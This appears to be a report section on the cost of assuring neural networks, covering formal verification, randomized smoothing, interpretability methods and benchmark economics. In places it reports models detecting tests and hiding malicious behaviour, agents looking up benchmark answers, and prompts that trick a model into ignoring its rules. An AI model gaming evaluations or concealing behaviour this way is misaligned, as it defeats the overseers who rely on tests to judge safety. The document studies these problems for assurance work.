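Undecided ReLUs may be the best quantity to count, because their number reflects the network, the number of inputs and the width of the ranges. One set of problems in the competition, Relusplitter, tests this idea. It mixes existing networks with versions rewritten to leave more ReLUs undecided without changing any output. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 problems. The tool nnenum, which had settled every ACAS Xu problem, settled only 24, although some of the original networks came from harder sets.

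Two networks with identical behaviour can need very different amounts of proof, so behaviour alone does not determine how much work a proof takes. The number of parameters does not determine it either, because most parameters feed neurons that may stay on, or stay off, for every input a narrow property covers, and those neurons add little to the proof.

The count has a serious drawback as a cost driver, because an estimator can compute it only after someone has trained the network and written the property. The computation is then quick, taking a single pass of bound propagation. The count is also only a rough predictor, since one split may decide many other neurons or none. A supplier could lower it by training the network to be easy to verify, but this is welcome because it also lowers the cost of the proof. Proofs built on an understanding of the network's mechanism can also reduce the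 number of cases.

Part of the cost is checking the tools. *SoundnessBench* reports that when only one tool claims to have proved a hard property, there is usually no known answer to compare it with. The competition therefore included 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 false proofs and CORA reported 18. A safety case that relies on a proof from only one tool would need evidence about that tool, a fixed cost that could be shared among many networks.

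### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is another way to get a guarantee, and it works with any classifier because it ignores the inside of the network. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer is far more common than any other, a small change to the original input can't change the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for the method and applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

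For noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within a distance of

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Nobody can compute the exact share for a large image classifier, because there are too many possible inputs, as *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) explains. Testers estimate it by sampling.

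Suppose that σ is 0.5 and all n noisy copies get the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.001^(1/n). A thousand copies give a radius of 1.23, and 100,000 copies give 1.91. A stronger claim requires more samples, but the calculation doesn't include the number of parameters, so a network a thousand times larger would need the same number of samples.

The time each sample takes does depend on the network's size. If one run takes a millisecond, 100,000 runs take 100 seconds for one photograph. A network that needs ten times the computation takes about 17 minutes. For most architectures, certification time therefore grows roughly in proportion to size, which is far slower than exponential growth but still matters when there are 10,000 photographs to certify.

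*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. It proposes deciding during sampling how many copies are needed, so that clear cases can stop early. Some of the work doesn't depend on the model. For a related guarantee, which limits how many input values may change, *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) needed a four-day computation for each setting, but could reuse the result for any model that takes images of the same size.

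The guarantee, however, has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The operator also has to keep sampling after deployment, so some of the computation moves from assurance to everyday use.

### What a proof covers

All of these methods prove that a stated property holds over a stated region of inputs. ACAS Xu suits them unusually well because its inputs are five physical quantities. An engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead and within this distance" as ranges of numbers, and the proof covers every such encounter, assuming the sensors are accurate.

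Networks that take photographs as input are harder to verify because nobody can write down the set of all pictures of, say, a runway. Verifiers usually prove instead that small changes to one picture leave the network's answer the same. Such a proof for VGG-16 supports no claim about a different photograph. To cover a whole task, someone would have to choose many pictures and argue that they represent the rest, which raises again the question of how varied a test set must be.

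A language model seldom has even a natural region of inputs to verify. The competition's closest attempt is safeNLP, which includes the task of recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its proposers used a language model to turn each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space, then drew the smallest box containing them. Each problem is to prove or refute that a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 433 and refuting 647.

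The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produced the points, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Some of the refutations may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. For a request such as "Summarise this contract accurately", nobody has a precise description of the allowed outputs, so a verifier has no property to prove yet.

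## Inspecting a model's internals as it grows

An assessor can examine how a network arrives at its answers even when nobody can write down a property to prove. This is useful because a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well in use. It might answer a thousand test questions honestly because it always answers honestly, or because it has detected signs that it is being tested. The outputs are the same in both cases, and only the internal computation differs.

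In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) hope that inspecting a model's internals could become a "test set for safety" and eventually support a safety case. They don't present this as a cost model, but if assurance requires knowing what a network computes, its cost should grow with the number of concepts the network has learned to represent and the ways it combines them. A model that had learned ten times as much would then take roughly ten times as long to check, even if its job were the same.

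### Sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. An activation rarely means anything alone, probably because the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers. It seems to do this by giving each concept a direction, or feature, that involves many of the numbers.

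Suppose a layer has only two numbers and represents three concepts:

- Paris: (1, 0)
- anger: (−0.5, 0.87)
- computer code: (−0.5, −0.87)

Activations of (−1, 1.73) are twice the anger direction, so the text is strongly about anger. This interpretation works only if few concepts are active at once. If all three concepts were equally active, their directions would cancel to (0, 0).

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. Its first layer calculates a strength for each feature and sets negative results to zero. In the example, anger gets 2, while the other two come out at −1 and become 0. The second layer multiplies each strength by the feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

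squared rebuilding error + λ × sum of feature strengths

where λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

### The scaling results of 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the AI company Anthropic's mid-sized model. They called a feature dead if nothing in a sample of 10 million tokens activated it.

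| Features | Dead | Live | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0M | 1 |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7M | 2 |
| 34M | 65% | 12M | 11 |

The features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception, but the set was far from complete. The model could list every London borough, yet the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that isolating a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

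The compute for training an autoencoder rises with the number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens. If the tokens must rise in proportion to the features, going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times the compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that the tokens needed for GPT-4 rose only with the number of features to the power 0.65, which would make the increase in compute about 1,500-fold. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested and cover a single layer. Templeton and colleagues thought finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

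Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, and only 7% of the features were dead. To measure how much the autoencoder missed, they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An older measure scores the same autoencoder at 98.2%, because it compares the result with deleting the layer's activations altogether, which ruins GPT-4's predictions. As with neuron coverage, a supplier could choose the measure that made its evidence look complete.

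Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. The larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, which is the most direct evidence that the work of inspecting a model grows with its number of parameters.

### Tracing a circuit

A list of features shows what a model represents but not how it uses it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way for researchers at Anthropic to follow the steps on one prompt:

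1. They train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates the model's feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately).
2. They run the prompt, record the active features, and add an "error node" wherever the imitation differs from the model.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, stays fixed.
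4. They remove the least influential features, typically nine in ten, which loses about 20% of the explanation.
5. They group the remaining features by meaning and test the explanation by altering those features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used its Texas features to reach the answer, although a shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active.

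The first step takes computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version takes 3,844 hours. The larger model has 4.5 times the parameters but its transcoder takes 18 times the compute, mostly because they chose 2.5 times the features and three times the training data. Model size accounts for a factor of about 2.4.

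People have to do the last step, which takes "a few hours of human effort" per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a few hours means three, and failures take as long as successes, each explained prompt takes about 12 hours of work.

Assuming the chip costs $3 an hour and the researcher $100 an hour, the larger Gemma transcoder costs about $11,500, and labour costs more than that after about 40 attempted prompts. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features and was trained on 16 billion tokens. If Haiku is at least as big as the larger Gemma (Anthropic doesn't publish its size), that transcoder would have cost at least $370,000 at the same chip rate, as much as the labour on 1,200 prompts.

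The method fails on some prompts. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter of the right option, but not how it identified that option, because the choice happened in attention, which the graph didn't cover. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention.

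Sharing tools can spread the fixed cost. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for popular open models, and Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such tools, describes replications by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind. The labour is harder to share. A forum post, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, proposes automating it, but its evidence comes only from short factual prompts on the smaller Gemma model.

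### Reading unspoken words

The Jacobian lens, a newer method, doesn't require training a dictionary of features. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measure how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and average the results over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. Applying a layer's matrix to its activations gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them. A larger model takes more computation per prompt and has bigger matrices, but the method doesn't set the number of prompts by the model's size.

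When Gurnee and colleagues used the lens in safety evaluations, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model's outputs gave no sign that it had detected a test. Removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. This is the best evidence so far for inspecting internals, since the outputs alone would have looked safe. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

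However, the basic lens can read only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens can read. Anthropic's companion article reports that a model without access to that part still conversed normally and recalled simple facts. A harmful habit that didn't depend on that part either might never show up in the lens.

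### Compact proofs

Researchers can also shorten a formal proof by understanding the model's mechanism. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. They aimed to prove a minimum accuracy on Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K numbers.

The obvious way to prove how accurate a model is would be to run it on every possible input. For inputs of four whole numbers from 1 to 64, that takes 64^4, or about 16.8 million, runs. A proof based on the model's mechanism can cover many inputs at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation of the mechanism into a program that reads the model's parameters and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy.

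An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the right answer starts with a lead of 5 points, and each of the three smaller numbers shifts that lead by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely. The model is right as long as the lead stays above zero. There are 125 combinations, and it fails in the four that add up to −5 or −6. A shorter proof checks only some of the shifts and assumes the worst about the others:

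| Shifts checked | Cases | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 96.8% |
| 2 | 25 | 88% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% |

The model's true accuracy is 96.8% whichever proof is used. The shorter proofs give a lower figure because they treat the worst shifts as if they always occurred together. Better understanding would make the proofs both shorter and more accurate. If the shifts partly cancelled, so that their total never fell below −4, someone who could prove that would need only one case to establish 100% accuracy.

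Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding how a network works shortens proofs about it, and that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors", their term for small deviations with no pattern to exploit. A proof must either check each deviation or assume the worst about it, and these worst-case assumptions add up to a looser bound. Larger networks presumably have more such deviations, but the study used a one-layer model on a toy task, which is weak evidence of how fast the problem grows. Branch and bound also saves work by ruling out cases together, but without needing a person to understand the network first.

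### Whether to count parameters, features or questions

Inspection fits the cost formula for certified software fairly well. Training the dictionary is a fixed cost for each model, and it rises with the model's size. The rest is the number of questions multiplied by the hours each takes to answer. A question might be "Why did the model refuse this request?"

The number of features is a poor measure of how much there is to inspect, because it depends on the autoencoder. San Francisco has one feature in one autoencoder and eleven in another, and Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the model contained. Checking them all by hand would also be impractical. At one minute each, Haiku's 30 million features would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years, and that would only check the labels, not how the features interact.

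The number of questions predicts labour better, but the time per question varies. A circuit graph takes more computation when more features are active in the prompt, so longer prompts need more computation. If human time rose in proportion to length, three hours for 50 words would become 300 hours for a 5,000-word chain of reasoning. Capable models now routinely produce such chains, and Anthropic says that both the method and people's interpretation of its results must improve to handle them.

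### Auditing for a single hazard

Defenders of inspection can reply that an assessor needs to understand only the mechanisms involved in a particular hazard, not the whole model. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found a feature for scam emails, and strengthening it made the model write one it would normally refuse to write. They say that once a dictionary of features exists, finding the ones for a particular purpose usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. On this view, the amount of work depends on the number of hazards, and a model with ten times the parameters need not take ten times the work.

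It is hard to know in advance which mechanisms matter. Templeton and colleagues give the example of Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for representations of black and white pieces, but the model represented each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent. An audit that looked only for colours would have missed this. A mechanism can also matter because it is switched off. Recognising a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features, and if this happens wrongly, the model may invent an answer. A standard circuit graph shows only active features, so an auditor has to suspect that a feature is missing before looking for it.

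Rare concepts make this worse, because the knowledge behind a serious hazard may appear in very little of the training text. Auditors might find the missing features by training a small dictionary on text about the hazard, if those features are missing because they are rare in the autoencoder's training data rather than in the model's own. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which was the cause, because the two datasets were so similar.

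Dictionaries and the Jacobian lens partly answer the objection, since both can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues unexpectedly found that a feature for inner conflict was active just before the model gave an untruthful answer, and that strengthening it made the model tell the truth. But a failed search is much weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent than a discovery like this is that one exists. A safety case usually needs to claim that a mechanism is absent, and for that an auditor has to examine enough different situations, whatever the model's size.

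## Inputs and tasks as the cost driver

If inputs and tasks drive the cost, an assessor can estimate the effort of assurance by counting the tasks the model will do, the variants of each task and the number of times each test is repeated. A model does harm through its outputs, however it computes them, so two networks with identical outputs, such as the original and rewritten networks in the Relusplitter problems, pose the same risk.

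Testing from outside is also practical because the tester only needs a way to grade the answers. The tester doesn't need the parameters, which many companies keep private, or a precise definition of every allowed output.

Most of the public cost data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Their developers mainly wanted to compare models, not certify one, and they don't propose a cost model for assurance, but the way they spend their money implies one.

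### The evaluation cost formula

cost = tasks × variants × repeats × price per run

A task might be "Summarise a news article". Its variants would include different articles, different wordings of the instruction, and copies with typing errors. Repeats are needed because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Testing 50 tasks, with 200 variants of each and four repeats of each variant, would take 40,000 runs and cost $400 at one cent per run. The number of parameters affects only the price per run.

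*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news. The benchmark, HELM, also includes versions of its inputs with typos or changes of dialect, and the team ran everything three times with different worked examples in the prompt. Most of the commercial models needed about 600,000 queries each.

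*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026), by members of the EvalEval Coalition, which studies evaluation, collects costs for many other benchmarks. The table expresses four evaluations in terms of the formula.

| Evaluation | Runs | Price per run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, for OpenAI's davinci | 606,253 queries | 1.4 cents | $8,440 |
| The Well (physics simulation) | 16 datasets × 5 learning rates = 80 | $30 | $2,400 |
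| MLE-Bench (data science contests) | 75 contests | about $73 | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench (replicating research) | 20 papers | $466 | about $9,300 |

In The Well, each run trains a network for 12 hours on one chip at $2.50 an hour, so a run costs the same whatever the network's size.

The formula leaves out the work of preparing the tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) say in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. This is a fixed cost that a tester can spread over many models.

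### How model size enters the price

In HELM, the commercial models that ran about 600,000 queries cost from $168 to $10,926 each to evaluate. The work was nearly the same for each, so almost all of that 65-fold difference comes from the prices charged for the models. The lowest cost overall was $85, for a code-writing model that ran only about a tenth as many queries.

| Model | Parameters | Cost on HELM |
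|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada | 350M | $169 |
| OpenAI curie | 6.7B | $846 |
| OpenAI davinci | 175B | $8,440 |
| Cohere small | 410M | $1,743 |
| Cohere xlarge | 52.4B | $1,743 |

OpenAI's largest model had 500 times as many parameters as its smallest and cost 50 times as much to test. Testing Cohere's largest model cost the same as testing its smallest, despite a 128-fold difference in parameters, evidently because Cohere charged one price for all its models. Prices are still a poor guide to model size. *LongCapHarness* (2026) lists $0.10 per million input tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters and $0.02 for one with 8 billion.

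Computing time is a better measure than price, because it excludes the seller's margin. Liang and colleagues ran two sizes of Meta's OPT model on the same type of chip with the same 851,178 queries. The model with 66 billion parameters took 2,000 GPU-hours. The one with 175 billion, 2.7 times as many, took 3,400 GPU-hours, or 1.7 times as much computing time.

The length of the answers can outweigh the effect of model size. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), nine models each worked through 60 simulated drug-research exercises. A model with 8 billion parameters used 5.3 GPU-hours and one with 32 billion used 4.7, presumably because the smaller model wrote more than three times as much text. In *Don't Pass@k* (2025), 20 models each answered 120 questions 80 times, and these 9,600 runs took between 48 and 894 GPU-hours, depending on the model.

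Grading adds a cost that depends little on the size of the tested model. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical benchmark, puts the cost of running Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at up to $359 and the cost of having a jury of language models grade its open-ended answers at up to $772. In *GISTBench* (2026), producing one small model's answers took 54 GPU-hours and judging them took 108.

These sums are small compared with the millions of dollars spent on certifying aircraft software. Running the textbook-based benchmark from *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) on six commercial models cost $129.90 in total, including grading. The benchmark is static, meaning the model reads each prompt and answers it once.

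### Agents, scaffolds and repeats

An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools and manages the steps. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. That is roughly 400 times the average price of a commercial query in HELM.

The price per run also varies far more for agents. Ndzomga (2026) analysed the leaderboard's records in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* and found that, on a benchmark of 50 software bugs, the cost per bug ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues left one model out of a web-browsing benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

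Some of this variation comes from the scaffold. On the web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 and another cost $1,577 for nearly the same accuracy, but they used different models as well as different scaffolds. Exgentic, a $22,000 study, provides better evidence. According to Hugging Face, it found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks and traced it to the choice of scaffold. If so, someone who knew exactly which model and tasks would be used could still misestimate the cost by a factor of 33. A developer who changes the scaffold may also have to pay to run the tests again.

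The leaderboard's $40,000 mostly covered one attempt at each task, and eight attempts would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, Hugging Face reports that success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2% (0.6^8). So the agent must be reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, and one run per task isn't enough to tell them apart.

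Paying for a run doesn't guarantee useful evidence. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also point out that a web agent gets the same score, zero, for declining to answer and for leaking a user's credit card number. A safety assessor would need to read the logs as well as the scores, which takes longer as the number of runs grows.

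### Why static benchmarks compress further

If many of the runs are redundant, testers can cut them. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) reduced HELM's computation by a factor of up to 200 with little change in the ranking. Their procedure tests a new model on 20 examples and estimates its rank. If the model is clearly far from the top, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, then 200, then 1,000, then the full set. Hugging Face cites another case, in which researchers cut a general-knowledge exam from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

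Such large cuts are possible because it takes little information to rank models. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 60%. On 100 random questions, the 20-point gap is about three times the typical sampling error, so the better model will almost certainly score higher. With 10,000 questions, a tester could distinguish models just two points apart, but a ranking rarely requires that precision.

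Agent benchmarks allow much smaller savings. Ndzomga kept only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, doesn't help rank the agents. The statistical information from a task with pass rate p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.05 at 95%. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, reducing their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face gives this factor as 2 to 3.5.

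Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks' starting sizes. The airline benchmark has 50 tasks, so a hundredfold cut would leave half a task. Ndzomga's reduced sets contain 15 to 95 tasks, and the shortened exam contains 100 questions. Ranking models therefore seems to take between a dozen and a few hundred items with either kind of benchmark, and the static ones started with far more. But each remaining item still costs much more when an agent has to work through it.

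The reduced sets also predict scores less well when agents use a scaffold that is missing from the earlier data. For such agents, Ndzomga's reduced sets predicted only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when the data included agents with the same scaffold. They still put about 90% of pairs in the right order at worst. A tester also has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark before the pass rates are usable.

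### Rankings and rare failures

These savings preserve the order of the models, but a safety case has to show that one particular model is acceptably safe. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000. A test of 10,000 questions would turn up about ten of these answers, which would lower the model's score by a tenth of a percentage point and hardly affect its rank. A test of 100 questions would rank the model just as well, but would have about a 90% chance of turning up none.

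Ndzomga's filter makes this worse, because it drops the tasks that agents usually pass. An assessor would especially want to know about failures on those tasks, because users rely on the agent for them. Ndzomga says the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability, and *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) warns that compressed benchmarks may understate a model's limitations. Perlitz and colleagues' procedure tests the weakest models least, but a hospital might buy one of those because it is cheap.

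So planners can't count on a hundredfold saving when they budget for assurance. The number of tests they need depends on the failure rate people will tolerate.

A tester who can run 3,000 queries could try 1,000 examples with each of three prompts, or 3,000 examples with one randomly chosen prompt each. Perlitz and colleagues found that the second plan gives more reliable results because it covers more variety, so testers don't have to run every combination of task and variant.

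They also found that removing examples from a scenario did little damage, but removing whole scenarios made the results unreliable. This supports counting tasks rather than examples. It also shows that the results depend heavily on which tasks someone chose to include.

### Who writes the list of tasks

Nobody can list everything people might ask a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and has no single intended use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) points out that a language model accepts gibberish too, and that both coherent and nonsensical inputs can produce harmful outputs. HELM's 600,000 queries are a negligible fraction of the possible prompts, as a tenth as many would be.

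Counting kinds of task is more manageable, but the count depends on how finely the tester divides them. Liang and colleagues define a scenario as a combination of a task, a subject area and a language. Their 16 core scenarios cover six tasks, all in English. Combining six tasks with ten subject areas and 20 languages would give 1,200 scenarios. Counting the datasets within the 16 core scenarios separately raises the total to 40. Similarly, one customer's 10 requirements became 1,000 further down the supply chain.

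The main objection to tasks as a cost driver is that the number of tasks depends on the tester, and a different tester would have written a different list. Before HELM, developers and researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues simulated other, equally reasonable choices of scenarios and found that they would quite likely have changed the ranking and the winner.

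Safety tests have the same problem. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) checked rules derived from existing agent safety benchmarks against newly generated unsafe cases. For an email agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the rules missed 32%, 40% or 56% of the new cases, depending on which of three methods generated them. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says it tested a limited number of scenarios and is very unlikely to have found every relevant kind of bad behaviour.

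Longer tasks give an agent more ways to go wrong. If it can choose among ten actions at each step, a ten-step task has ten billion possible sequences. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a shift towards testing an agent's declared workflows, its rules for using tools and its restrictions, because testers cannot cover every possible action. This gives testers a finite list of things to check, but only if the restrictions hold in use.

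The number of tasks is known early, and it reliably predicts the cost of running the tests once the tester knows the price per run. But a supplier can lower that cost by shortening the task list. This matters less for a model with one job, such as reading postcodes, because the customer can specify the test conditions and refuse a shorter list. A customer of a general-purpose model can specify only its own uses.

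### Sampling from real use

Defenders of testing can reply that a complete list is unnecessary. If the model is already in service, the operator can grade its answers to a random sample of real requests. Each kind of request will appear in the sample in proportion to how often people make it.

If 20 of 1,000 sampled answers are wrong, the failure rate across all requests is probably between 1% and 3%. The precision of this estimate depends on the sample size, not on the number of possible prompts (10^94) or the number of parameters in the model. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. This is a good answer to the objection for ordinary failures in ordinary use.

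Sampling works less well for rare inputs. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. A service that handles ten million requests a day would still receive about 100 dangerous ones each day.

A sample of past inputs can miss new kinds of input. Before launch, a model has no user requests to sample. Its developer can use requests made to an older model, but people may ask a better model to do new things, and an agent with a new tool will meet situations that appear in no log. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) says that test sets which match real use and cover abnormal cases are costly to build and go out of date quickly. The operator would therefore have to keep paying for new samples and grading, even if the model never changed.

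The reply fails against attackers, who deliberately choose inputs that cause failures. A prompt that tricks the model into ignoring its rules may not have appeared in any of yesterday's requests, but thousands of people may use it tomorrow once someone posts it online. Its past frequency gives no useful estimate of its future frequency, and a larger random sample of old requests doesn't fix this.

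The tester therefore has to add tests for rare, new and hostile inputs. The tester can't work out how many from the random sample, because the number depends on which failures could cause harm and how often people would accept them.

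## Hazards and tolerated failure rates as the cost driver

Before they test anything, safety engineers list the failures that could cause harm and set a tolerable rate for each. They then pay for the evidence that each rate requires. On this view, a network that may kill someone at most once in a million uses needs about a thousand times as many tests as a postcode reader that may misread one letter in a thousand, even if the two networks are the same size.

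Hazards affect only the rigour multiplier in certified aircraft software, and DO-178C sets no failure rate. Aviation regulators do set failure rates for hardware, and some have proposed setting them for trained networks.

### From a hazard to a requirement on a network

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) provides template safety arguments and a process for producing the supporting evidence while developers build a learned component. Both are meant to justify the claim that the component is acceptably safe as part of a larger system, such as a car. A network's errors therefore matter to the extent that they contribute to a hazard in that system.

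Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the arithmetic for an aircraft braking system. A camera films the taxiway, and a network looks for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn a distracted pilot. The hazard is that the aircraft approaches a sign and no alert sounds. Pai derives the requirement in four steps:

1. The pilot is still the main safeguard, so the severity is minor, and the tolerable rate is one failure in 1,000 flight hours.
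2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard, divides this allowance among the components. The one containing the network may overlook a sign in one taxi operation in 5,000.
3. The network sees each sign in 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six.
4. The network may therefore miss the sign in up to 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more in 12 images is about one in 20,000, well within the target.

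A 10% miss rate is tolerable only because the network gets 12 chances to see each sign. Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent, since consecutive images show the same sign in the same light. In the extreme case, the network would miss one sign in ten in all 12 images, and the system would fail 500 times as often as the target allows. Pai argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement, provided testers check the result on realistic sequences. Those checks are essential because a 10% miss rate on separate images guarantees very little about performance on a sequence.

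Pai also calculates that the requirement needs 26,393 independent test images to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the number of images. In both Pai's method and that of Hawkins and colleagues, the hazards determine what work is needed, though neither includes a cost model.

### The number of failure-free trials

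For rare failures, testers usually run many trials and hope to see none fail. If the chance of failure is p per trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The tester chooses n so that a system with failure rate p would have only a small chance, α, of passing. Setting e^(−np) equal to α gives

n = ln(1/α) / p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the number of trials is three divided by the tolerable rate.

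| Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 uses | 15,000 |
| 1 in a million uses | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of trials needed from 3 million to 4.6 million, whereas making the tolerable failure rate ten times lower increases it to 30 million. Allowing for one failure at 95% confidence requires about 4.7 million trials.

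For the braking system, 15,000 failure-free approaches to signs would support the target without assuming that misses in consecutive images are independent. At 12 images per approach, that is 180,000 images, about seven times Pai's figure.

The formula doesn't include parameter count, so model size again affects only the price of each trial. At 1.4 cents each, the cost per query of testing OpenAI's davinci for HELM, 3 million trials would cost $42,000. At $1.84 each, the average for agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they would cost $5.5 million. Grading could cost more than running the model. If a person earning $50 an hour spent a minute on each answer, grading would cost $2.5 million.

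### Why nobody tests to one in a billion

The usual target for catastrophic failures on airliners is fewer than one per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this target is reasonable, because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But 3 billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years.

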